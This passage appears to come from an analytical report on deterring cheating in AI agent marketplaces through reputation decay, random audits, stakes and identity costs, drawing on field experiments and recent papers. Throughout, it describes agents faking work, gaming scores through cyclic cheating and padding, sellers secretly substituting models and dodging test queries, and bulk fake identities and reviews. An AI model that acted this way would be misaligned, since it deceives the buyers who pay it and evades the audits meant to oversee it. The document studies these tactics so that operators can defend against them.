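Decay can deter cheating only if the score is worth something to the seller. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on this question. An established eBay dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names he also ran. The amount buyers were willing to pay was higher under the established name by 8.1% of the selling price.

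A second experiment compared new seller names with and without bad feedback. According to Resnick and colleagues' 2003 version of the study, one or two bad ratings had no effect on price, even though these sellers had few good ones. If buyers ignore a newcomer's first bad ratings, how fast those ratings decay hardly matters. AI buyers might pay closer attention to them than the postcard buyers in the experiment did.

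Buyers may not need a very long record either. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) fits a model to eBay data and a survey, and estimates that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with a likelihood above 95%. The result is similar for the invented agents in the freeze example, where a rule that labels an agent a cheat after six failures in 25 jobs misclassifies about 3% of honest agents and 3% of cheats. A moving average with λ = 0.92 has about as much random variation as a plain average of 25 ratings, so by this measure an operator could discount old ratings quite fast without losing much accuracy.

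These two results allow a rough estimate of how much money a seller loses by ruining its reputation. Suppose a seller of $100 items has to start again, and its 8.1% disadvantage shrinks steadily to nothing over 25 sales. It loses about $101, roughly the price of one item. That would deter a seller from keeping one buyer's money, but not from keeping ten buyers' money on the same afternoon. The exact figure means little, because it rests on a single postcard dealer and a guess about how the disadvantage shrinks. But even if the true loss is several times larger, reputation alone won't stop a short burst of fraud, whatever the decay rate.

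### A simulated marketplace from 2019

Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019), in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, tested different retention factors well before today's agent marketplaces existed. They simulated 1,000 agents trading daily for six months, with nine buyers for every seller. A fifth of the agents were scammers who worked in rings, buying from each other and leaving each other top ratings. The scammers made ten times as many trades as honest agents, at lower prices. The reputation system weighted each rating by the money spent.

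Kolonin and colleagues call the retention factor "conservatism" and tested values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The next table shows the share of honest buyers' spending that went to scammers when every agent started with a score of 0.5.

| Average honest purchase compared with a scammer's | No reputation system | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 0.06% | 0.48% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
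| 20 times as large | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| 100 times as large | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.06% |

Fast forgetting did best in the last row and by far the worst in the first, where it left buyers much worse off than having no reputation system. The weighting of ratings by price may explain this. A scammer who made ten times as many trades as an honest buyer, at a tenth of the price, spent the same amount each day, so the scammer's fake ratings counted about as much as the buyer's genuine ones. With λ = 0.1, yesterday's ratings made up nearly the whole score, and a ring could refresh its fake ratings every day. When fake trades were at a hundredth of the price, they carried a tenth of the weight, and recent ratings were mostly genuine.

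Kolonin and colleagues preferred λ = 0.5 as a compromise. In the last row's market, 97% of honest sellers scored above their cutoff for separating honest sellers from scammers at λ = 0.5, compared with 86% at λ = 0.1. They also found that, in markets with weekly shopping surges, updating scores weekly cut losses to scams from 0.36% to 0.05% in the setting where fake trades cost the most. This fits Dellarocas's argument for waiting.

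Small differences in these results are weak evidence, because some of the paper's other measures vary erratically between settings. The agents were also scripted. No scammer built up a good reputation to exploit later, and no new agents joined, so the simulation provides little evidence about the two situations in which decay matters most.

### SwarmScore

Current proposals for agents mostly use simpler rules. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes a score that an agent could carry from one marketplace to another. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted. The revision of 4 September 2026 keeps the scoring formula from the March version.

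SwarmScore counts only the last 90 days. It combines browser tasks that a verification system has confirmed with deals that went through an escrow payment system:

score = 400 × share of tasks verified × min(1, tasks/100) + 600 × share of deals settled × min(1, deals/50).

An agent's reputation score can reach a maximum of 1,000. A higher score reduces the share of each payment held in escrow, from 100% at a score of zero to a minimum of 25%, and the agent receives the rest immediately. Scores of 700 and 850 also qualify an agent for two higher trust tiers, provided it has done enough recent work.

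The two factors in each half are meant to stop a lucky beginner from getting a top score, but they also mean that an agent with fewer than 50 deals loses nothing for a failure. The number of deals cancels out, so the agent gets 12 points for each deal that settles. An agent with 38 settled deals out of 40 has 456 points from this half. If it takes ten more jobs and fakes them all, it has 38 out of 50 and still has 456 points. SwarmScore is therefore a running total of successes until an agent passes the 50-deal cap, after which it becomes an average that failures can lower.

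Stone acknowledges that the score doesn't measure honesty or reliability beyond 90 days, and lists padding the record with cheap trades as a known attack. A $5 deal counts as much as a $500 one, so padding costs far less than it would under Kolonin and colleagues' weighting by money spent.

### Cheating in cycles

Decay lets a patient agent build up a good reputation, cheat, and then rebuild it. The temptation is strongest where a higher score no longer earns the agent more. Suppose buyers will hire any agent whose moving average is at least 0.8, with λ = 0.9. An agent can fake one job, do the next six properly and repeat this cycle indefinitely without falling below 0.8. An honest agent that fails 10% of its jobs by accident would be below 0.8 roughly 9% of the time. If pay rose in proportion to the score, each faked job would reduce the agent's later pay by the same amount whatever its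 score, so it would have no reason to build up a reputation before cheating.

SwarmScore has a flat stretch of this kind at the top, because the escrow share reaches its minimum at a score of about 938. An agent with a perfect record over 100 tasks and 50 deals could have faked five of the deals without affecting its tier or payments. Those failures stop counting after 90 days, and the agent can then fake five more.

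A bigger danger is that an agent will use a high reputation to defraud many buyers at once. At the top score, it gets $750 of a $1,000 payment before it delivers anything. If it accepts fifty such jobs in an hour, it can leave with $37,500. No retention factor prevents this, because the ratings arrive too late. The operator would have to limit the total amount an agent can hold in advance payments for undelivered work.

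For slower cycles, the operator could let accidental failures fade from an agent's record but keep a permanent count of proven frauds. Buyers would then see that an agent with a clean quarter had cheated in each of the previous four. However, an agent with a permanent mark has a strong reason to come back under a new name, and an agent that fakes work carefully may never have a fraud proven against it.

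### Agents that trade rarely

Decay also harms honest agents that have few customers. Suppose a reputation score gains one point for each good job and fades by 15% a week. An agent that does one perfect job every four weeks can never get above 2.1 points, while an agent that works weekly and botches 60% of its jobs averages about 2.7.

Under SwarmScore, a flawless agent with 20 tasks and 10 deals in 90 days scores 200, and 84% of each payment stays in escrow. An agent that fails 15% of its 100 tasks and 15% of its 50 deals scores 850, which puts it in the top tier with only 32% of each payment in escrow. A buyer with an unusual legal question might be much better off with the first agent, but an automated search for a high score will pick the second.

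Counting decay in trades instead of weeks keeps agents from losing reputation during quiet periods, but an owner could then put a well-rated agent aside for a year, give it a cheaper model, and bring it back with the old score. To prevent this, the operator could mark down any agent whose model has changed, provided owners report the change truthfully.

### Where an idle score should end up

If scores do fade with time, they have to fade towards something. A general rule for an agent with no trades is

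new score = *b* + λ × (old score − *b*),

where *b* is the level it approaches. Suppose newcomers start at 0.5 and λ = 0.85. After ten idle periods, an agent that had 0.9 falls to 0.18 if *b* is zero, and to 0.58 if *b* is the newcomer's 0.5. Fading to zero is hard on the honest agent. After only four idle periods it would have a better score if it registered again as a newcomer.

Fading to the newcomer's score has the opposite fault, because a cheat who does nothing rises from 0.1 to 0.42 over the same ten periods. Kolonin and colleagues preferred a starting score of 0.5 with fading to zero, but their agents could not re-register.

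A mixed rule avoids both results. Scores above the newcomer's level fade down to it, and scores below it stay put until the agent earns better ones. A cheat can then no longer wait out its punishment, though it can still start afresh under a new name if new names are easy to get. Dellarocas addresses this by giving every newcomer the worst possible score, which sacrifices some efficiency. SwarmScore does the same, and gives a zero to newcomers, agents that have been idle for 90 days and agents that have failed every job. Its score certificate also lists the number of tasks and deals behind the score, so a buyer's agent can tell a newcomer from a cheat if its owner has told it to check.

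## Random audits

Bad work lowers an agent's reputation only if someone notices it. The buyer whose agent checked 50 of 500 invoices may leave a top rating, and then the retention factor makes no difference. Random audits can catch such cheating even when the buyer is satisfied. They leave most trades unchecked and rely on the threat of a penalty.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent can gain *g* dollars by cheating on a trade. The operator audits each trade with probability *a*, an audit of a bad trade finds the violation with probability *d*, and a finding costs the agent *F*. The agent doesn't know in advance which trades the operator will pick. Its average gain from cheating is

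*g* − *a* × *d* × *F*,

so an agent that cares only about the average stays honest if

*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*, which means *a* ≥ *g* / (*d* × *F*).

The threat works like a charge of *a* × *d* × *F* on harmful trades only. A tax graded by harm has the same aim, but it requires the operator to recognise a harmful trade as it happens, while an audit only requires the operator to recognise one on close inspection.

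*F* includes everything the agent loses because of a finding, so it depends on when the agent is paid. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models an AI service in which a checker re-runs requests at random. The seller is paid on delivery, because waiting for a possible check would slow the service down. A seller caught cheating therefore keeps the payment, and the operator can take only the seller's stake.

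Since the three factors multiply, a high audit rate deters no cheating if the penalty is zero. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a design for checking AI computations that includes "light audits", which can't take anyone's stake. The paper predicts that these audits will deter cheating anyway. They can do so only if a bad result can lead to a penalty, for example by triggering the design's full challenge, in which a committee can vote to take the seller's stake.

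### Audits in the example market

In the example market, the most profitable harmful trade earns the cheater $10. Suppose an audit finds 80% of violations, the penalty is $40 and each audit costs $1. To deter every cheat, the operator must then audit 10 / (0.8 × 40) = 31.25% of trades. Only the 100 honest trades remain, so the operator audits about 31 of them. Welfare is the $500 from those trades minus $31.25 in audit costs, or about $469, compared with $410 without audits.

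| Audit rate | Harmful trades left | Cost of audits | Welfare | Welfare without cheats' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $0 | $410 | $260 |
| 15.6% | 20 | $19 | $391 | $241 |
| 23.4% | 10 | $26 | $442 | $354 |
| 31.25% | 0 | $31 | $469 | $469 |

The second row is the worst of the four. Every harmful trade gains at least $5, so an audit rate of 15.6% or less costs money but has almost no effect on the cheats. An operator that tried a small programme first and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that audits don't work.

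On Becker's measure, which counts the cheats' gains, full deterrence is worth $90, so auditing raises welfare as long as each audit costs less than about $2.90. If the cheats' gains are excluded, the limit is about $7.70. If each audit takes $1 of the operator's labour and $2 of the audited agent's time, it costs $3, and the programme lowers welfare by about $4 on Becker's measure.

### Wrongful findings

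If 2% of audits of honest trades wrongly find a violation, an honest trade carries an average penalty of 0.3125 × 0.02 × 40, or 25 cents. The two or three honest trades with gains below 25 cents no longer happen, which lowers welfare by about 31 cents. The operator saves a little on audits, so welfare stays at about $469.

The threat of audits has driven out every cheat, so every agent that pays a penalty is innocent. Honest traders pay about $24 in undeserved penalties, and an agent that makes 100 honest trades has a 47% chance of being penalized at least once.

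These figures assume the penalty is a fine. With a freeze that costs the agent $40, welfare drops to about $445. A second, independent audit before any penalty would cut wrongful findings from 2% to 0.04%, but it would also miss some real cheats, so the operator would have to raise the audit rate to 39%. Welfare would then be about $460 with either penalty. The second audit therefore improves welfare when the penalty is a freeze, but fairness is the only reason to add it before a fine.

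Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence when an agent is choosing between real and fake work on the same job. If *f* is the chance that an audit wrongly condemns honest work, the condition becomes *a* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*. The required audit rate rises only to 32% when *f* is 2%, but it rises to 62.5% when *f* is 40%.

### Rare audits with large penalties

The deterrence condition depends only on the audit rate multiplied by the penalty. Audits cost money, while imposing a fine costs almost nothing. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average punishment, society should push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the punishment enough to keep that average the same. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them harshly.

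| Penalty | Audit rate that deters every cheat | Cost of audits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 100% | $100 | $400 |
| $20 | 62.5% | $63 | $438 |
| $40 | 31.25% | $31 | $469 |
| $400 | 3.125% | $3 | $497 |

The effective penalty is limited to what the operator can collect. If an agent has a stake of $40 and its owner is out of reach, a $400 penalty in the rulebook is really a $40 penalty, and an operator that audits only 3% of trades will deter nobody. With these numbers, if the penalty is below about $14, full deterrence costs more than it is worth on Becker's measure. If it is below $12.50, some cheating remains profitable even when the operator audits every trade.

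Large penalties also change who suffers from mistakes. Wrongful penalties average 25 cents per honest trade whether the operator audits often with a $40 penalty or rarely with a $400 penalty. One honest trade in 160 loses $40 in the first case, and one in 1,600 loses $400 in the second. A firm with a thousand agents can treat either as a running cost, but a person with one agent may reasonably avoid a marketplace that could take $400 by mistake.

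Becker didn't think real offenders cared only about the average. He cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment. On his account, this means offenders like risk, so the best policy keeps both the chance and the punishment moderate. He also mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they find a punishment too severe. A human reviewer who has to take $4,000 from an agent over a $10 job might hesitate for the same reason.

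### Certain audits of village roads

A field experiment in Indonesia comes close to testing what happens when the audit rate rises to 100% and the other two factors stay weak. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were about to build a gravel road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. A village normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency. In randomly selected subdistricts, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

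Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some material is always lost, even in honest construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure this loss. He then calculated the missing money as the difference between what a village said it had spent and the road's estimated cost.

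The share of money missing fell from 27.7% in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit to 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain, a drop of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. For the roads alone, the fall is only marginally statistically significant, and one of Olken's three methods puts it at 4.8 points. The evidence for a fall is stronger when he includes side projects such as culverts and retaining walls. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, so the threat of an audit probably caused most of the change.

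Officials who were certain to be audited still left a fifth of the money unaccounted for, probably because the chance of provable detection was close to zero. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or tenders that nobody had put in writing. Olken found very few cases, if any, with enough evidence to prosecute. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose from a public reading of the results. More relatives of project officials also got jobs on the audited projects, perhaps because the auditors didn't look at who was working there.

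An audit that confirms that an agent filed a complete log has the same weakness. To catch the agent that checked 50 of its 500 invoices, the auditor has to recheck some of them. Suppose 5% of the invoices contain an error and an honest agent would have found every error. Rechecking 20 invoices catches the dishonest agent 60% of the time, and rechecking 60 catches it 94% of the time. But an operator that can do 60 rechecks should spread them over three jobs, 20 to each. If agents faked all three jobs, the operator will catch 1.8 of them on average, compared with 0.94 if it spends all 60 rechecks on one job.

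The benefits of the Indonesian audits still exceeded their cost. Olken estimates that each audit cost about $500, including villagers' time and the harm from the taxes that funded it, and brought a net benefit of about $245. This estimate subtracts the $468 that officials no longer stole as a loss to society, much as Becker would. Without that subtraction, the net benefit is $713. Both figures depend on the assumption that each dollar of stolen material reduces the road's value by $3.41. Olken adds that an audit rate of 25% or 50% might have achieved most of the effect for much less money.

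### Records that a third party keeps

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection from both groups.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else, such as an employer, had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The earlier audits and the letters had significant effects on how much of this self-reported income people declared, and none on the rest. Higher tax rates, which raise the gain from cheating, increased evasion as the deterrence condition implies, but only slightly.

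An operator can therefore audit much less if it gets the facts from someone other than the seller. If a hired agent claims to have used $70 of computing on a report, the computing provider could confirm the bill. The operator could then reserve its audits for claims that nobody else can confirm, such as the agent's claim to have read the sources it cited.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, they changed the market to give auditors a reason to report accurately. The auditors became more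 truthful and passed far fewer plants that were over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The last result matters most for deterrence. The plants cut their pollution after the reports became more truthful, even though the legal limit did not change. In terms of the condition, the reform raised *d*.

A marketplace would repeat Gujarat's mistake if it let sellers choose and pay their own safety certifiers. The operator could instead assign the auditors and pay them a flat fee from a common fund. It would also have to check the auditors, because the deterrence condition applies to them too. If a seller offers a $5 bribe for a clean report and the operator rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty for a false report has to be at least $50, and larger if rechecks sometimes miss false reports.

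*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a committee for auditing agent skills like those on ClawHub. In its analysis, 20 auditors vote on each skill, and any auditor on the losing side forfeits twice the basic reward. If the other 19 vote truthfully, a bribed auditor loses money and doesn't change the verdict. But the paper assumes an honest majority. If a publisher bribed enough auditors to win the vote, the honest ones would pay the penalty.

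Paying auditors for findings creates the opposite bias. In *EigenAI*, the checkers who decide a challenge share in the stake that a guilty seller forfeits, so they earn more if they find the seller guilty. About two thirds of the committee must agree, but this requirement helps much less when all the checkers gain from a guilty verdict than when they are independent.

### Random and targeted checks

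Random audits spend most of the effort on honest agents. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) measured how much this can weaken enforcement. They worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random. J-PAL's summary of the project, which has the same title, gives the sample as 960 industrial plants in Gujarat. The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others.

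When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The researchers used a model built from the experimental data to estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution by three times more than the same number of random ones would have. That comparison is simulated, but the researchers measured the small effect of the extra random visits directly in the experiment.

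Part of the explanation is that doubling the chance of an inspection does little if most inspections have no consequences. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014, working-paper version) estimated that the regulator mostly penalized extreme polluters. Random inspections usually reached other plants, and on average they cost a plant about half as much as ordinary inspections did.

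Targeting could help a marketplace just as much. The imperfect detector from the discussion of taxes flags 80% of harmful trades and 10% of honest ones. If the operator audits only flagged trades, auditing 39% of them is enough to deter a gain of $10, because a harmful trade then has about a 31.25% chance of being audited (0.8 × 0.39). The operator audits about four honest trades instead of 31, and welfare rises to $496. Charging $12 on every flagged trade gave only $432, because the charge stopped ten honest trades that an audit can clear.

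Auditing the trades that a detector flags works only while a cheat can't predict which of its trades will be flagged. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes this problem for a system that checks the layers of a language model, which are the successive stages of its computation. If the auditor always checks the most important layers, a seller who knows this can tamper with another layer without being checked. The paper proposes that the auditor sometimes check the important layers and sometimes a random set, and make the selection only after the seller has committed to a result.

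A mixed rule for the example market might also audit 10% of unflagged trades. That would cost $9, but with a $40 penalty, a cheat that had learned to avoid the flag would lose only $3.20 on average and keep cheating. Deterring a $10 gain at those odds would take a $125 penalty. With smaller penalties, the random audits are mainly useful for the information they provide. They can reveal kinds of cheating that the detector misses, and they give the operator a fair estimate of the harm rate, whereas findings from targeted audits depend on where the operator looked.

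Although the Gujarat regulator had dealt with the same plants for years, Duflo and colleagues judged its information on their pollution to be poor. The operator of a new marketplace, whose sellers registered last week, would know much less and should probably start by choosing more of its audits at random.

### Checking which model a seller ran

Random audits suit the sale of access to language models because a customer pays for a named model but receives only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it "model substitution" when a seller secretly answers with a different model from the one it bills for, usually to save money. The seller can try to avoid detection by recognising test questions and answering them with the real model, or by mixing answers from both models at random.

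Some sellers appear to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models without publicly documenting where their answers come from. It directly audited 24 of the models on offer, and the answers from some had the statistical fingerprint of a different model. Fingerprints are indirect evidence, and the paper claims substitution only where they match a specific alternative.

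Testing from outside is hard because honest sellers also differ: they may set the model to give more or less varied answers, or add their own standing instructions. An early test, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), covered compressed versions of a model as well as full replacements. It is much harder to detect a seller that swaps the model on only a tenth of requests. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), tests that had to allow for the same range of honest settings couldn't detect this at all from 200 requests.

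*API-TAIL* checks for individual answers that would be unusual for the named model under any honest setting. It detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and wrongly flagged honest sellers at most 6.9% of the time. If an operator tested every seller monthly at those rates, a penalty of about 1.6 times the monthly saving would deter this kind of cheating. But if only five of 100 sellers cheated, the test would flag about three of them and up to seven honest sellers at the same rates, so a flag is a reason to investigate but a poor basis for taking a seller's stake. Repeating the test may not help much, because an honest seller with unusual settings could fail it every time.

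More direct methods inspect the computation. Some blockchain systems accept a result unless someone challenges it. *TAO* (2025) adapted this approach to AI models and added random audits, with deposits at stake on both sides. If the check misses one bad result in 1,000, challenging or auditing 5% of results catches 4.995% of the cheating, so the penalty has to be about 20 times the gain to deter it.

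*IMMACULATE* (2026) shows how random sampling can make up for a weak check. Suppose a seller cheats on 10% of requests and a check detects a bad answer only 1% of the time. Each random check then has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the seller, and the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one finding is

*N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many requests the seller handles. An auditor can easily run that many on a service with billions of requests a day, but not on an agent that sells 40 reports a month. The example also assumes no false alarms. The auditor would expect only three true findings in 3,000 checks, and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce the same number against an honest seller.

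*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) calculates how large the penalty for cheating must be when an audit is likely to miss it. In one setting for a large model, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding a single false piece of the computation. The penalty must then be more than 53.7 times the gain if the checker audits every job, and more than 537 times if it audits one in ten. At the lower audit rate, the penalty must exceed $5.37 for a seller that saves a cent per request, which is easy to collect, and $268,500 for an agent that gains $500 by faking a code review. The paper offers these ratios as illustrations and doesn't recommend them as deposits. A seller that swapped the whole model would presumably have to falsify much more than one piece, which would make an audit more likely to catch it.

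### Conduct just after an audit

An agent may comply less carefully after an audit if it doesn't expect another one soon, and some schedules make that expectation reasonable. Suppose the operator audits one randomly chosen trade out of each agent's 30 per month. An agent audited on its third trade can cheat safely on the remaining 27. If the operator instead gives each trade an independent one in 30 chance of being audited, the average number of audits is the same, but every trade remains at risk even after an audit. The drawback is uneven coverage, since about 36% of agents will have no audits in a given month and a few will have several.

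Olken's experiment guarded against this. The auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction, and afterwards every village in the audit group, including that one, received a letter announcing an audit at the end. The villages that had already been audited lost about as much money as those that hadn't. This is mildly reassuring, though every village in the group knew that the final audit was certain, and a marketplace can't promise certain audits at a reasonable cost.

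A penalty can make a seller more lax later because it leaves the seller with less to lose. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, a seller that fails an audit loses a fraction of its current stake. If the fraction is half, a seller with $80 loses $40 the first time and $20 the second, so the audit rate needed to deter it doubles after each failed audit. An operator can avoid this by suspending the seller until it restores the full stake.

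### Agents that ignore the odds

The deterrence condition assumes that someone compares the gain with the risk, but an AI agent may not do so. Its owner may have told it to finish as many jobs as possible without mentioning the stake, or its model may tend to skip tedious checks whether or not this is profitable. After losing the stake, the owner might still change the instructions or the model, but this would take time and require a penalty large enough for the owner to notice.

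Audits reduce the harm from an agent that never reacts to them only by removing it. With an audit rate of 31.25% and a detection rate of 80%, each bad trade has a 25% chance of leading to a finding, so an agent that cheats every time makes four bad trades on average before the operator bans it. With Becker's rarer audits and a $400 penalty, it makes 40. The two policies equally deter an agent that weighs the gains from cheating against the expected penalty. But at $12 of harm per bad trade, an agent that ignores penalties does $480 of damage on average under Becker's policy, compared with $48 under the first.

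An operator should find out how its agents respond to audits before it cuts the audit rate to save money. It could copy the design of the Gujarat inspections by doubling the rate for a random group of agents, telling their owners, and comparing the group's violations with those of the other agents after a month. If the informed group cheats as often as the rest, a larger penalty is unlikely to help, and the operator would do better to spend its money on finding and removing bad agents sooner.

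## How the levers depend on each other and on lasting identities

An audit deters cheating only if a finding leads to a penalty, and most of the penalties come from the other levers. The operator can take the agent's stake, lower its score or freeze the agent. Audits also provide better information than buyers can for setting scores and deciding on freezes, because they can catch faked work that satisfied the buyer.

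The operator also has to hold an agent's stake until any audit is over, because otherwise the agent could withdraw it on delivery, before an auditor looks at the work. The stake has to grow with the number of open jobs, too. If one $40 stake covers all of an agent's work, and the agent fakes ten jobs at once for a gain of $10 each, it gains $100 and risks $40, so no audit rate makes the stake a deterrent.

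### Paying for the audits

A transaction tax can pay for audits. In the example market, deterring every cheat with a $40 stake requires auditing 31.25% of trades at $1 each, and a charge of 31.25 cents on every trade covers the bill. The charge stops about three honest trades, which together were worth 49 cents, but auditing them would have cost 98 cents, so welfare rises slightly, from $468.75 to $469.24. The flat charge lowered welfare when it was used to drive out cheats, but here it raises welfare because it equals the expected cost of auditing each trade.

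Fines are a worse source of money. Once audits deter every cheat, the only fines left are the $24 or so from wrongful findings, which isn't enough to pay for the audits. An operator that relied on fines would also have a reason to tolerate wrongful findings.

A charge also makes a fake reputation more expensive. When scammers in a ring buy from each other, as they did in Kolonin and colleagues' simulation, the money comes back to them. At 31.25 cents per trade, 1,000 fake sales would cost the ring $312.50. *Anduin* (2026) proposes ratings that are provably costly to fake and built only from payments that agents have already settled through x402, a payment system for software. It objects to paid evaluators partly because their fees can dwarf payments of less than a cent. A $1 audit has the same problem, so a marketplace for tiny trades would need much cheaper checks.

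### The combined deterrence calculation

The basic condition for random audits can include every loss that follows from a finding. If a caught agent forfeits a stake *S*, loses reputation worth *R* and suffers a freeze that costs it *Z*, the operator must audit at least

*a* = *g* / (*d* × (*S* + *R* + *Z*))

of trades, where *g* is the gain from cheating and *d* the detection rate. But an agent can escape a bad score and a freeze by registering again. If a new identity costs *c*, those two losses together can't exceed *c*, and the condition becomes

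*a* = *g* / (*d* × (*S* + min(*R* + *Z*, *c*))).

The table uses a gain of $10 and a detection rate of 0.8.

| What a caught agent loses | Total loss | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of $40 | $40 | 31% |
| Stake, and reputation worth $20 | $60 | 21% |
| Stake, reputation, and a freeze costing $20 | $80 | 16% |
| The same penalties, but a new identity costs $5 | $45 | 28% |
| Reputation and freeze only, and a new identity costs $5 | $5 | Impossible |

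Cheap identities remove most of the benefit of adding reputation and freezes. If agents also post no stake, deterrence is impossible, because a cheat loses only $4 on average even if the operator audits every trade. Raising the price of an identity helps only up to $40, because above that a caught agent would rather keep its old name and accept the punishment.

The $20 figures are assumptions. Because a newcomer has no reputation to lose, deterring one takes an audit rate of 21% even with permanent names, compared with 16% for an established agent. An operator therefore has some reason to treat newcomers with more suspicion, even if most of them are honest.

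### Why free names force distrust of newcomers

Friedman and Resnick proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. An earlier version, Friedman and Resnick (1999), contains the full model. Players meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

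When names are permanent, players can trust newcomers and punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails if players can change names freely, because an offender can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single violation, but then one malicious player or one mistyped key would end cooperation for everyone.

What works is to make newcomers pay dues. Veterans cheat newcomers with probability *q*, and newcomers cooperate anyway. The cost follows in four steps:

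1. Cheating a cooperator brings an extra gain of 1.
2. A cheat who returns under a new name loses 2 if it meets a veteran who collects dues. If it meets another newcomer, it loses 1, because as a veteran it could have collected dues itself. The average loss is 2(1 − α) + α = 2 − α.
3. The cheat is still in the game next round with probability 1 − α, so dues deter cheating if *q*(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.
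4. In each round, a share α(1 − α) of the players are veterans facing a newcomer. Each act of cheating lowers the total gain by 1, so the smallest sufficient *q* costs α/(2 − α) per player.

If a tenth of the players change each round, veterans must cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet, and the community loses 5.3% of its possible gains. Most of the newcomers they cheat have done nothing wrong.

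Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Without that disadvantage, people would gain by cheating and starting again under a new identity. The most efficient way to create it is to transfer gains from newcomers to veterans. Restricting newcomers to small jobs is less efficient, because nobody benefits from the large jobs they miss. By this standard, the 8.1% price disadvantage of new sellers in the eBay postcard experiment was fairly efficient, since buyers kept the difference.

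### Agents that can multiply

The dues system works less well for AI agents. An owner can copy an agent a thousand times, register every copy today and let them all build up a history at once. The owner's established agents can also collect dues from its new ones, so the owner keeps the money. Random matching rules this out in the model, but agents in a marketplace usually choose their trading partners.

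Short-lived agents are another difficulty. An owner may create an agent for one job and delete it an hour later. By the formula in step 3, once turnover passes about 38% per round, dues can't deter cheating even if veterans cheat every newcomer. (The proofs cover turnover only up to 30%.)

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what agents' owners do when names are nearly free. It examines ERC-8004, an open standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. Between late January and 13 May 2026, owners registered 173,473 agents on three blockchains. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the identities.

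The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can evade the rule by rating from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' wallets to whoever first funded them, and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated, depending on the chain. A shared funder is indirect evidence, because one firm may fund wallets for many independent customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to agent after agent, which looks more like automation than honest reviewing. Without the flagged ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base, one of the three chains, would have no ratings left.

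On Base, pushing an agent's average score above 90 out of 100 typically cost about a quarter of a cent. The typical agent there had received only 70 cents in payments, so few people had much to lose yet.

Fake reviewers can also attack honest agents. The standard sets almost no limit on the value of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. If an operator froze agents automatically when their scores dropped, a competitor could trigger a freeze for less than a cent. Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians or trimmed averages and limiting each owner's influence, however many wallets the owner has. They also suggest that reviewers could put up a stake and lose it if their rating is successfully disputed.

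*AgentValve* (2026) limits the damage without trying to identify the owners. The limit depends on how much honest agents will risk with others. If three honest agents each extend $20 of credit to members of a ring, the ring can take at most $60 from them, however many names it uses. But honest newcomers also start with no credit, so this is another form of distrust.

### Deposits

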